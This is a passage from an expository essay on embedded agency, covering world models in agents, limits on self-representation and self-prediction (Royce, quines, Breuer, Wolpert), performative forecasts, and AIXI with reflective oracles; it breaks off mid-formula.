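An agent can know every transition probability exactly and still be unable to answer some questions about cause and effect. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. Both might cure the same half, or each might cure exactly the patients the other would not. An agent that gives each patient one drug sees the same cure rates in either case. Nayebi shows that an agent can therefore succeed at these tasks without knowing what would have happened to a particular patient under the other drug.

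### How the theorems and the experiments fit together

The theorems apply only to agents that succeed at the goals used to extract the model. The taxi networks were excellent at ordinary journeys, but two of the three could rarely complete a route when each turn had a 10% chance of becoming a detour. A network with a false map has to fail at some journeys, and the detours led to such failures. If those networks had handled every detour and destination, their choices would have implied an accurate map.

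As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. For example, an agent that only has to name a legal Othello move can confuse two boards with the same legal moves without making a mistake that turn. But it will eventually make a mistake if it has to plan far enough ahead for the difference between the boards to matter. This is also why the bound on the model's error shrinks as the goals become longer.

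The orbit experiment tested for a different kind of world model from the one Richens and colleagues define. They count an agent as having a world model if its choices are enough to work out how likely each next state is. The orbit network predicted the next position almost perfectly, but that position can be calculated from either Newton's law or an ellipse. A theorem about transition probabilities cannot show which of the two an agent uses, or whether it could apply what it has learned to forces it was never asked to predict.

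## An observer describing its own state

The taxi networks modelled streets and the orbit networks modelled planets, but none of them had to model itself. An embedded agent is part of its world, so a complete model of that world would have to include the agent. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no agent can have such a model, because the part describing the agent would need all the room the agent has, leaving none for a model of everything else.

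The argument is correct for some kinds of self-model and wrong for others. A program can hold a complete description of its own code, but no part of a machine can record every state the whole machine might be in.

### A map of England on English soil

The American philosopher Josiah Royce described the difficulty in *The World and the Individual* in 1899. Suppose someone levels a patch of ground in England and draws a perfect map of the country on it. The map is now part of England, so it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a smaller one still, and so on without end.

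England is roughly 600 kilometres long. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, the first map is 600 metres long, the map inside it is 60 centimetres long, and the next is 0.6 millimetres long. The fifth map is only a few atoms long, so nobody could draw the sixth.

On an ideal surface without atoms, however, the endless series of maps involves no contradiction. The maps shrink towards a single point, which lies at the place it represents. Royce accepted this and used the series to illustrate infinity. The mathematician Richard Dedekind had already defined an infinite collection as one whose members can be matched one-to-one with the members of just a part of it. No finite collection has this property, so an agent with finite memory cannot keep a bit-for-bit copy of itself in one of its own parts.

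### Programs that print their own text

A description does not have to be a bit-for-bit copy. This program, in the language Python, prints its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name s. In the template, %r marks a gap, \n stands for a line break and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. Because the program uses the same text as both the template and the filling, the template does not have to contain a copy of itself, which would lead to an endless series of copies within copies.

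Douglas Hofstadter named such programs quines, after W. V. O. Quine. The American logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem, in 1938. It implies that we can rewrite any program so that it can use its own complete code.

The proof uses the same trick. Let Q be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data. Q might count the letters in the text, for example, or search it for errors. We want a program that runs Q on its own text. We can turn any two-input program into a one-input program by writing the first input into its code, which programmers call hard-wiring.

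Let B be a program that takes a text y and some data, hard-wires y into the program that y describes, and runs Q on the resulting text and the data. Let N be B with B's own text hard-wired as y. When N runs, it hard-wires B's text into B, which produces N's own text, and then runs Q on that text and the data.

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) applies the theorem to a Q that outputs the text it receives, which gives a program that prints itself. Svozil concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can represent a complete theory of itself. He adds that there is no general method for finding this theory, and that a system that had it still could not predict everything it will do.

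Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann used a similar method to design an automaton that reproduces. It occupies a grid of cells, like patterns in the Game of Life, and carries a tape that describes all its machinery but not the tape itself. The automaton first follows the tape's instructions to build a second set of machinery. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machinery. If the tape had to describe itself, it would need an endless series of descriptions within descriptions, like Royce's map.

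A complete self-description can even be much shorter than the agent. Suppose a robot's controller consists of 1,000 identical modules that each take 5,000 bits to specify. Describing every module separately takes 5 million bits, but a program that specifies one module and repeats it 1,000 times takes little more than 5,000. The memory that holds this program is also part of the robot, so a complete description must include the program's text. The recursion theorem shows that a program can include its own text in its output.

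So the size argument fails for an agent with enough regularity in its design, just as it fails for a large world that a short rule generates. But compression would not help if the robot had also stored a million readings from a noisy sensor, because those are as hard to shorten as a million coin tosses.

### A two-bit register in a three-bit machine

The Python program prints the same two lines every time it runs. Those lines describe its code, not the contents of the computer's memory at any moment. An agent that wants to record its present state has a harder task.

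Suppose a machine has three bits of memory, so it can be in any of eight states, and it uses the first two bits as a register to record its own state. The register has only four possible contents, so no code can give each of the eight states a different one. If the register contains 01, for instance, the machine could be in state 010 or state 011. Adding a bit to the register would not help, because it would also add a bit to the machine, leaving eight possible contents for sixteen states.

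The register could identify the machine's state exactly if fewer states were possible. Suppose the wiring forces the register's first bit to equal the machine's third bit. Only 000, 010, 101 and 111 can then occur, and the register has a different content in each. The register is now a complete record of the machine's state, but only two of the machine's bits can vary freely, which halves the number of possible states. The record is also useful only to someone who knows about the wiring.

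Recording can destroy information too. If the original machine is in state 011 and copies its third bit into the first, it moves to 111. The register now holds a correct record of the third bit, but nothing in the machine shows whether the first bit used to be 0 or 1.

Svozil argues that self-inspection always disturbs what it inspects. In classical physics an observer could make the disturbance arbitrarily small, for example by using a very light probe on a very heavy object. In quantum mechanics any measurement exchanges at least one quantum, which sets a minimum disturbance. His formal proof assumes that measuring a property always changes it. This assumption does not hold for the three-bit machine, which can copy its third bit without altering it.

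### Breuer's theorem

Counting states doesn't settle the question for infinite systems, because an infinite system can have as many states as one of its parts. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is finite or infinite.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains, Breuer begins with a map from states of the measuring apparatus to states of the whole system. For any set of apparatus states, the map gives the states of the whole that are compatible with finding the apparatus in that set after the measurement. The proof needs two assumptions:

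- At least two different states of the whole leave the apparatus in the same state.
- The map is consistent, so if the apparatus is in state *a*, every state of the whole inferred from this is one in which the apparatus is in state *a*.

Let *s* and *t* be two different states of the whole in which the apparatus is in the same state *a*. To identify *s*, the apparatus would have to end up in a state compatible with *s* alone, and by consistency that state can only be *a*. Identifying *t* would likewise require *a* to be compatible with *t* alone. Since *a* cannot meet both requirements, the apparatus cannot identify both *s* and *t*.

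This proof does not depend on how the states change over time, so the theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or random.

The proof is short, so the theorem rests mainly on its first assumption. Royce's ideal map is consistent because it violates that assumption. The map always matches the country perfectly, so a hedge in England can't move without the map changing too, and two different Englands never share a map. The three-bit machine with the extra wiring violates the assumption in the same way. A real agent satisfies it, because many things outside its records, such as the vibrations of the atoms in its circuits, vary independently of them.

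The theorem still allows an observer to learn a lot about itself. The three-bit machine can learn the value of any one of its bits. It can even identify some of its states exactly. If state 110 never occurs, for example, a register containing 11 shows that the machine is in state 111. One part of an agent can also keep a full record of another. A laptop that hibernates copies its working memory to its disk, and the copy can be perfect because it does not have to include the disk itself.

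An outside observer can also measure parts of a system's state that an observer inside it cannot. A second machine with a three-bit register could read all three bits of the first, but neither machine could fully record the state of the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in quantum mechanics, an apparatus cannot measure all the quantum correlations between itself and another system, but a further apparatus observing both can.

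### A property the observer cannot test

Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that an observer cannot get around Breuer's theorem by testing its properties one at a time and adjusting itself to suit each test. There would still be some properties it could not determine.

In his model, the observer's state determines which yes-or-no question it asks about a system. The observer tests a property perfectly if its answer is right whatever state the system is in. This rules out a detector that is stuck on "yes", which might be right half the time without observing anything. When the observer examines itself, or an identical system in the same state, the same state determines both the question and the correct answer.

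Suppose an observer has three possible states, A, B and C. Each row of the table lists the answers it would give in one of those states.

| State of the observer | Answer about A | Answer about B | Answer about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| Correct answers for "answers no about itself" | no | yes | no |

In state A, for example, the observer tests whether a system is in state A or B. Only state B has the property of answering "no" about itself. The correct answers for this property differ from the first row in the first column, from the second row in the second, and from the third row in the third, so no state of the observer tests it. Changing the answers in the table would not help, because a state that tested this property perfectly would have to answer "yes" about itself exactly when it answers "no".

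The argument works for any number of states. For a finite observer, we can also count the properties that none of its questions test. The three-bit machine has eight states, so it can represent at most eight different questions. Its states have 2⁸, or 256, yes-or-no properties, so at least 248 of them go untested.

Aerts himself applies the argument to the property of being a perfect observer of something. He reasons that if an observer correctly reports that it is not a perfect observer, that report was a perfect observation, so the observer should have reported the opposite. One step is doubtful because it assumes that an observer that correctly judges its own accuracy must also be accurate about the original property. But his main conclusion, that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, doesn't depend on that step, because the property in the table is enough to prove it.

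Aerts accepts that real observers can test many properties with a high probability of success. A second observer could check whether the first is accurate, but it cannot fully check itself, and a third observer checking the second would have the same problem.

### Self-knowledge and knowledge of other things

An observer with an incomplete record of its own state can still learn the full state of another object. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) study observers made of classical particles that follow deterministic laws. If an observer's record consists only of its particles' positions, the record cannot specify the observer's own state, because it leaves out their momenta. Such an observer can learn every position and momentum in the object it measures if it has twice as many particles as the object and starts from an exactly known state.

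Conversely, an observer whose record is its entire state may learn little. Gonda and colleagues consider repeatable measurements, which would give the same result if immediately performed again. How much the observer can learn from them depends on how much it knows about the starting state of its measuring equipment. If it knows nothing, it learns nothing about the object. If it knows half the equipment's variables, such as the positions, it can learn at most half of the object's. If it knows all of them, it can learn all of the object's. This holds whether the observer's record covers half its own state or all of it.

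A complete record is useful to an observer that only needs the object's earlier state. The observer can get this record by swapping states with the object, which makes its own state an exact record of the object's state before the swap. The swap also replaces the object's state, so a second measurement would not give the same result.

Gonda and colleagues describe a record of the entire state as complete self-knowledge, but this is self-knowledge in a very weak sense, since a stone's state also specifies itself exactly. They also assume that the observer knows how the measurement works and which starting states were possible, but they do not require its record to contain this information. An embedded agent would have to store it somewhere, so it would need a model of how its own instruments work.

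### Design, present state and summary

An agent's self-model can describe at least three things, and its chances of being accurate differ for each. One is the agent's design, meaning its structure and the rules it follows. The design may stay the same for years and may have a short description, so the agent's model of it can be exact.

No record inside an agent can specify the agent's complete present state in every case. Updating the record also changes that state.

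The third is a summary of the present state. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, but it can store the percentage of memory in use in seven of them. A vast number of states share each percentage, so the figure can be exactly right even when it takes account of the seven bits that hold it. As with any lossy compression, the agent has to choose which facts to keep and then track them as they change.

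Even a good summary cannot guarantee its own accuracy. A memory meter stuck at 40% shows the same figure as a working meter when 40% of the memory is in use. A second program could check the meter, but a fault could freeze that program too.

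## A predictor asked to predict itself

An agent that records its present state may run out of room for the record. Predicting its own future raises a different problem, because the prediction can change what happens. The simplest example is a machine that predicts its own next action and then does the opposite.

Suppose a computer controls a red light and a green light. It displays a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. A faster processor would not help, because there are only two possible predictions and both are wrong.

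The machine's behaviour is still regular. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that a short deterministic program can act against any prediction it receives. If the computer displays "red" whenever it cannot find a correct prediction, an engineer watching it knows that it will flash green. The computer could even store that fact in its own memory, but it cannot put the correct colour on the display that controls the lights.

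Putnam's sequence defeats a learner by the same kind of reversal, but this machine defeats itself.

### From Popper to Scriven

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a predictor cannot foresee all of its own future states, even under the deterministic laws of classical physics. According to Ismael, Popper wanted to play down the novelty of indeterminism in quantum mechanics.

In two of his three arguments, Popper claimed that a predictor would have to describe its own describing and could never hold enough information about itself. His other argument used Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, can prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer today whether it will be able to say tomorrow if the information it then holds is consistent, and he argued that the computer cannot predict this. But an engineer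 could build a computer that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and that computer could easily predict its reply.

Popper later defined "scientific" determinism as the doctrine that the future of any closed physical system can be predicted to any chosen precision, "even from within the system" (quoted in *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics*, 2016). The machine with two lights is a counterexample if the prediction has to appear on its display. But the machine could exist in a completely deterministic world, so Popper's doctrine requires more than determinism.

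In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the idea of deliberately acting against a prediction. In his *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, nobody tells the chooser the prediction. She has the same information as the predictor, so she works out the prediction herself and does the opposite. This led to a debate about whether she would have time to finish the calculation before choosing. Ismael avoids the problem by having the predictor reveal its prediction before the chooser acts. However fast the predictor is, she can then respond to a prediction that is already fixed.

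### Wolpert's inference devices

The computer scientist David Wolpert extended the argument from prediction to observation and memory. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes any device that does one of these things using three concepts:

- A history is everything that happens in the universe, from beginning to end. The laws of physics allow some histories and rule out others.
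- The set-up is how someone has configured the device, including the question it has to answer.
- The answer is the device's final "yes" or "no".

A weather computer's set-up includes its program, its data and a question such as "Will it rain in Paris at noon tomorrow?" The computer is part of the universe, so the history determines both its set-up and its answer.

A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some set-up of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history that contains that set-up. The definition puts no limit on how the device works or how long it takes.

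Wolpert proves that no device, however it is set up, can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" in any history. If the device answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer is not "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because the correct answer was then "yes".

The question can also be about the world at a later time, without mentioning the device. Suppose a computer gives its answer at 9 a.m. in a classical universe, where the state at any moment fixes both the future and the past. Take every possible state of the universe in which the display shows "yes" at 9 a.m., and let H be the set of states they lead to by noon. If we ask the computer whether the universe at noon will be outside H, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the computer answers "no".

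The computer would still answer incorrectly if it had unlimited computing power, complete knowledge of the laws and the present state, or even the correct answer loaded beforehand. If the program contains the statement "the universe will be outside H" and the computer therefore displays "yes", the universe will be inside H. The proof does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics, and Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that it would hold even if agents could send signals faster than light.

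Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found it "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits a predictor, but thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. Wolpert describes some of the proofs as almost trivial and says they are interesting for what they imply.

The theorem rules out a single device that can infallibly answer every question, but Wolpert also proves that, for any quantity that can vary, one can define a device that infers it. A second computer could therefore correctly predict the answer that the first one gets wrong.

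### Two devices that predict each other

Suppose we ask two devices, A and B, to predict each other's answers. Wolpert calls them distinguishable if every set-up of A can occur together with every set-up of B. He proves that at most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other.

To infer B's answer, A needs a set-up for the question "Will B answer yes?" under which A's answer is always the same as B's. It also needs a set-up for "Will B answer no?" under which their answers are always different. In this example, A has both.

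| | B's set-up 1 | B's set-up 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's set-up 1 | same answers | same answers |
| A's set-up 2 | different answers | different answers |

For B to infer A, the table would need one column in which the answers are always the same and another in which they are always different. But the second column would cross A's row in which the answers are always the same, so the answers in that cell would have to be both the same and different. Adding more set-ups would not remove the contradiction.

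The proof depends on every cell being possible. If someone wired the devices together so that their set-up numbers always matched, only the top left and bottom right cells would remain, and each device could infer the other. Three devices can also infer one another in a circle, even if every pair is distinguishable, but not if someone can choose all three set-ups independently.

Wolpert also studies devices that are only sometimes right. In the simplest case, each device has two equally likely set-ups, independent of the other's. In the table above, A is always right about B, but B is right about A only half the time, which is no better than guessing. If the top left cell is "same" and the other three are "different", each device can answer one question perfectly and has to guess at the other, so each is right 75% of the time on average. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores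 1, Wolpert proves that the product of the two scores is at most 1/4. Both devices score 1/2 with the second table, so their product equals this limit.

### What Laplace's demon would need

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. This intellect, later called Laplace's demon, would see the future as clearly as the past. Ismael asks what would happen if the demon lived inside the universe and had to predict which of two lights a box would flash, then reveal its prediction to the box, which always flashes the other light. Determinism seems to guarantee that the prediction would be right, but the way the box works seems to guarantee that it would be wrong.

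Part of her answer is that determinism does not guarantee that anyone inside the universe could have the demon's knowledge. The laws fix the future only when combined with the total state of the world. In Newton's physics, no list of past events fixes even the next moment, because something missing from the list might interfere. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some causes of a future event may not yet have reached the predictor. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the earth, so a flare that left the sun five minutes ago could disturb a radio here in three minutes, but nobody on earth can know about it yet.

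Ismael goes further and argues that, in relativity, there is no objective fact that such distant events have already happened. The limit on prediction does not depend on this claim about the nature of time.

The demon would fail even in a sealed room where outside influences made no difference, so missing information isn't the whole explanation. The colour of the light depends on the prediction, so any calculation of the colour must include the prediction itself. Determinism fixes what the demon will announce and which light will flash, but it does not make the two match. An observer outside the room could predict both, as long as she did not tell the box.

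Laplace's demon is therefore possible in principle as an outside observer, but no inhabitant of a world that allows such boxes could announce every prediction and always be right. This does not refute determinism or show that the box or a contrary person has free will.

The failure also requires the outcome to depend on the prediction. In Ismael's example the box receives the prediction, while Scriven's chooser works it out for herself. If neither happens, for instance because the prediction stays in a sealed envelope, it could be correct. Ismael notes that forecasts have a negligible effect on tides but can have a large effect on elections and share prices. An astronomer who answered 10,000 questions about tides and eclipses, and one about the box, could still get every question right except the one about the box.

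### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster who knows how people will respond to a forecast can sometimes account for their response. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, argued that a public forecast can be correct even if it changes what people do. They relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that, under certain conditions, a continuous function maps some point to itself.

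Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and her actual share is then

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

She would get 80% of the vote if the forecast were 0%. Each extra ten points in the forecast lowers her share by five points, perhaps because some supporters decide she doesn't need their votes. A forecast p is correct if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.533.

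| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 80% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |

The pollster can reach this value by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the share it would produce, because each step halves the distance from 53.3%. This method doesn't always work. If the response were f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 80% would lead to 20%, then back to 80%, and so on forever, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct.

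For a single share of the vote, a correct forecast must exist if the actual share responds continuously to the forecast, meaning without sudden jumps. The actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

The box with two lights breaks the continuity condition if it receives a forecast probability of green, flashes green when that probability is below one half, and flashes red otherwise. The true probability of green then jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half, and no forecast is correct. If the box tossed a fair coin when the forecast was exactly one half, that forecast would be correct. Reflective oracles, a class of idealised machines that reason about one another, use randomness in this way.

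Real votes also come in whole numbers, so they are not continuous. With 1,000 voters, a forecast of 533 votes gives 533.5, and a forecast of 534 gives 533. If half-votes round up, both forecasts are wrong by one vote, and no other forecast is exactly right. So the theorem does not guarantee an exact forecast for a finite electorate, though the error here is tiny.

Economists have disagreed about how far the argument extends. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* instead concludes that accurate forecasts are always possible and efficient to compute, however they influence the data.

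That result draws on outcome indistinguishability, which counts forecasts as accurate if a chosen set of tests cannot distinguish them from what happens. Forecasts can pass some tests while favouring the wrong outcome every time. Suppose a forecaster alternately gives the box 49% and 51% as the probability of green, and the box flashes green after each 49% and red after each 51%. Over 1,000 rounds, half the flashes are green and the average forecast is 50%, so a test that compares only these averages finds no error.

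Sometimes each of several forecasts would come true if people believed it, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. For example, depositors who believe a forecast that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but if they believe a forecast that it will survive, it may survive.

### The time it takes to predict a program

Some predictions fail because they take too long to compute, even when nobody is trying to defy them. Running a program is one sure way to find out what it will print, and no general method is substantially faster.

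No program can correctly predict, within a million steps, whether any given program will print 0 or 1. For any proposed predictor P, we can write a program D that runs P on D's own text, which D can obtain by the recursion theorem, and then prints the opposite of P's prediction. If P has made no prediction after a million steps, D stops running it and prints 0. Either way, P fails to predict D correctly in time. D finishes in little more than the time it takes to run P for a million steps and count them. The same argument works for any time limit, and computer scientists call the precise version the time hierarchy theorem.

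The theorem allows shortcuts for particular programs, but no method can find one for every program. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations.

A computer that simulates itself in full faces a stricter limit. It has to simulate every step it will take, including the steps of the simulation. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation never gets ahead of the computer. A separate machine twice as fast could simulate it and finish early. The computer can still predict some things about itself, for instance from its schedule that it will start a backup at midnight.

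The physicist Seth Lloyd used limits like these to explain why people feel free. As Ismael summarises his argument, a person trying to foresee her own decision is like a computer trying to predict its own output. No general method can tell her whether she will reach a decision. This follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. She also generally cannot find out what she will decide without doing something at least as complex as making the decision. Her choice therefore feels open until she has made it, even if the laws of physics had already settled it.

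Ismael thinks the ability to defy a prediction better explains why people think they are free. If a fast simulation told the chooser what she would decide, she could use that information to do the opposite. Solving the halting problem would not take away that ability.

Her objection does not make Lloyd's argument redundant. Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs and has no wish to be contrary. If someone showed her a reliable prediction that she would take the first job, she might happily take it. The time needed to work out her choice might explain why she could not have known it earlier, but her power to defy predictions does not. Lloyd's limit applies only to general methods, though, so a friend who knows her habits might still guess correctly in seconds.

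Ismael also describes deciding as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. A machine asked "Will your answer be yes?" is right whether it answers yes or no. Similarly, when the woman asks herself what she will decide, the answer she settles on is her decision, so she cannot be wrong about it, though she may still fail to carry it out.

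## Logical inductors and reflective oracles, learners designed to model themselves

The box that defies every definite forecast can still match a forecast of one half by tossing a coin whenever it receives that forecast. Researchers have used this to design learners that can hold beliefs about themselves without contradiction. Logical inductors are programs that assign probabilities to their own future outputs. Reflective oracles allow idealised machines to reason about one another, and they also fix a gap in the best-known theory of an ideal agent, which leaves the agent out of the world it models.

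### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter proposed the agent AIXI in 2000 by adding actions to Solomonoff's mixture. At each step AIXI acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return percepts, and shorter programs get more weight. AIXI picks the action with the highest value, where

value of action a = Σ ξ(e | a) × (reward in e + value of the best action after e), summed over the percepts e.

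Here ξ(e | a) is the mixture's probability of percept e, given the history so far and the action a. Suppose one step remains. Under a hypothesis with weight 0.7, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under another with weight 0.3, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 3. The expected reward is 0.7 for the left lever and 0.9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one.

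AIXI is like Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. One of its hypotheses could predict that its rewards will stop after a hammer hits its processor, but none could predict that the blow will change how it chooses.

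A program can approximate the probabilities in each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, but no program, however long, can approximate AIXI's behaviour that way. AIXI's choice depends on which of two values is higher, and when the values are close, their order can keep changing as the estimates improve. AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI, a second AIXI, or a screen that shows what AIXI would do. Wyeth and Hutter note that exact AIXI may be harder to compute than anything limit-computable.

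### Treating actions as part of the data

An obvious fix is to have Solomonoff's mixture predict actions and percepts together as a single sequence. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no proof that it would. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses still don't include the process that chooses its actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

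In their simple test world, each action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept copies it, so the record might run 00 11 11 00. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they show that for some action sequences the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of percepts, given the actions, falls to zero. Such an action sequence must be uncomputable, because the mixture converges on every computable record. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because it takes the actions as given and has "copy the action" among its hypotheses. By dominance, the probability it assigns to the series never falls below a fixed positive number.

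Rescaling the mixture's predictions to add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, fixes the failure. Suppose the mixture gives 60% to the percept 1 after the action 1, 0.1% to the percept 0 and 39.9% to no further output. Rescaling raises the probability of the percept 1 to 99.8%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that the original AIXI considers, whatever the actions, provided the interaction never ends. The unscaled mixture therefore fails because it keeps assigning probability to the record ending, not because it favors the wrong percept.

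They doubt that the fix extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. It is also unknown how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions. It might never choose a sequence on which its predictions fail, in which case the adversarial result would not matter, but nobody has proved that it learns to act well.

Joint AIXI also, unusually, treats its own actions as evidence about the world. If the hypotheses that predict rain also predict that the agent will take its umbrella, taking the umbrella counts as evidence of rain.

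### How a reflective oracle works

Another approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent itself. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles for this purpose in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers to one kind of question. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether an ordinary program will ever stop. It cannot do this for programs that consult the oracle itself, because such a program could ask whether it will stop and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle can answer questions about the programs that consult it.

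*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines queries to a reflective oracle. Each query is the question of whether a program T, given an input x, prints 1 with a probability greater than a threshold p. T may toss coins and consult the oracle.

- If T prints 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle must answer "yes".
- If T prints 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle must answer "no".
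- In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The last rule applies when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and it can also apply when T sometimes runs forever without printing anything.

A contrarian machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if the oracle answers "no". It can refer to itself in the query because the recursion theorem lets it use its own code.

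| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that the machine prints 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | "no" | no |
| 70% | 30% | "no" | no |
| 50% | 50% | either | yes |
| 30% | 70% | "yes" | no |
| 0% | 100% | "yes" | no |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by tossing a fair coin, so the machine prints 1 half the time. If the machine used a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer "yes" 70% of the time, and the machine would print 1 with probability 0.3.

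Other queries about the same machine have definite answers. Asked whether the original contrarian prints 1 with a probability above 0.4, the oracle always answers yes. For 0.6, it always answers no. A second program can approximate the true value, one half, by repeatedly halving the range, and ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth. No finite number of queries determines the value exactly, so a cleverer contrarian can't find it and act against it. The oracle gives the correct odds, but they don't help predict which digit will appear.

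Programs that may never finish leave the oracle some freedom. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the program's chance of printing 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.8. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the oracle must choose one number in that range and answer every query about the program accordingly.

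### Why a reflective oracle exists

We can describe an oracle as an infinite list of probabilities, one for each query. Given any such list, we could in principle work out how every program behaves when using it, and then which answers the rules permit. The list is a reflective oracle if its answers are among those permitted.

For the contrarian machine, the required answer switches from "yes" to "no" at one half. The rules permit any answer at exactly that point, so a self-consistent value exists. A generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all queries at once. Wyeth and colleagues note that the original proof was non-constructive, so it showed that an oracle exists but not how to find one.

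Leike and colleagues then found a search that converges to a reflective oracle. At level k, a candidate assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether the candidate obeys the rules, which takes finite time. If the candidate passes, the search moves to level k + 1 by adding a query and refining the probabilities. If no refinement passes, it backs up and tries another candidate. There are 729 candidates at level 3 and about 10³⁰ at level 10.

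Rounded versions of a true oracle pass the test at every level, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each candidate has finitely many refinements, so the search can backtrack to each level only finitely many times. Every answer therefore settles eventually, which makes the oracle limit-computable. But nobody running the search can tell whether a particular answer has settled yet.

A reflective oracle therefore cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to predict the oracle's answer to a question about that program. The program could then do the opposite without any randomness, and no answer would be consistent.

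### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever. They proved that if each player gives some prior weight to the others' actual strategies and plays the best strategy given its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. These conditions are hard to meet together because a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so the set of strategies they all consider has to include the best replies of players who consider that same set.

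A small set of strategies can contain each player's best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they repeat the game and consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. A player who expects the other to defect first in round 50 does best to defect from round 49 onward, which is also a strategy of this form. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. Adding that reply would change what the players believe, which could change the best reply again.

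Leike and colleagues use the set of all environments that programs with a reflective oracle can generate. A program with the oracle can also compute a mixture over this whole set, so the mixture belongs to the set, and so do the strategies that are best according to it. To choose between actions A and B, an agent describes a program that prints 1 with probability

(value of A − value of B + 1)/2,

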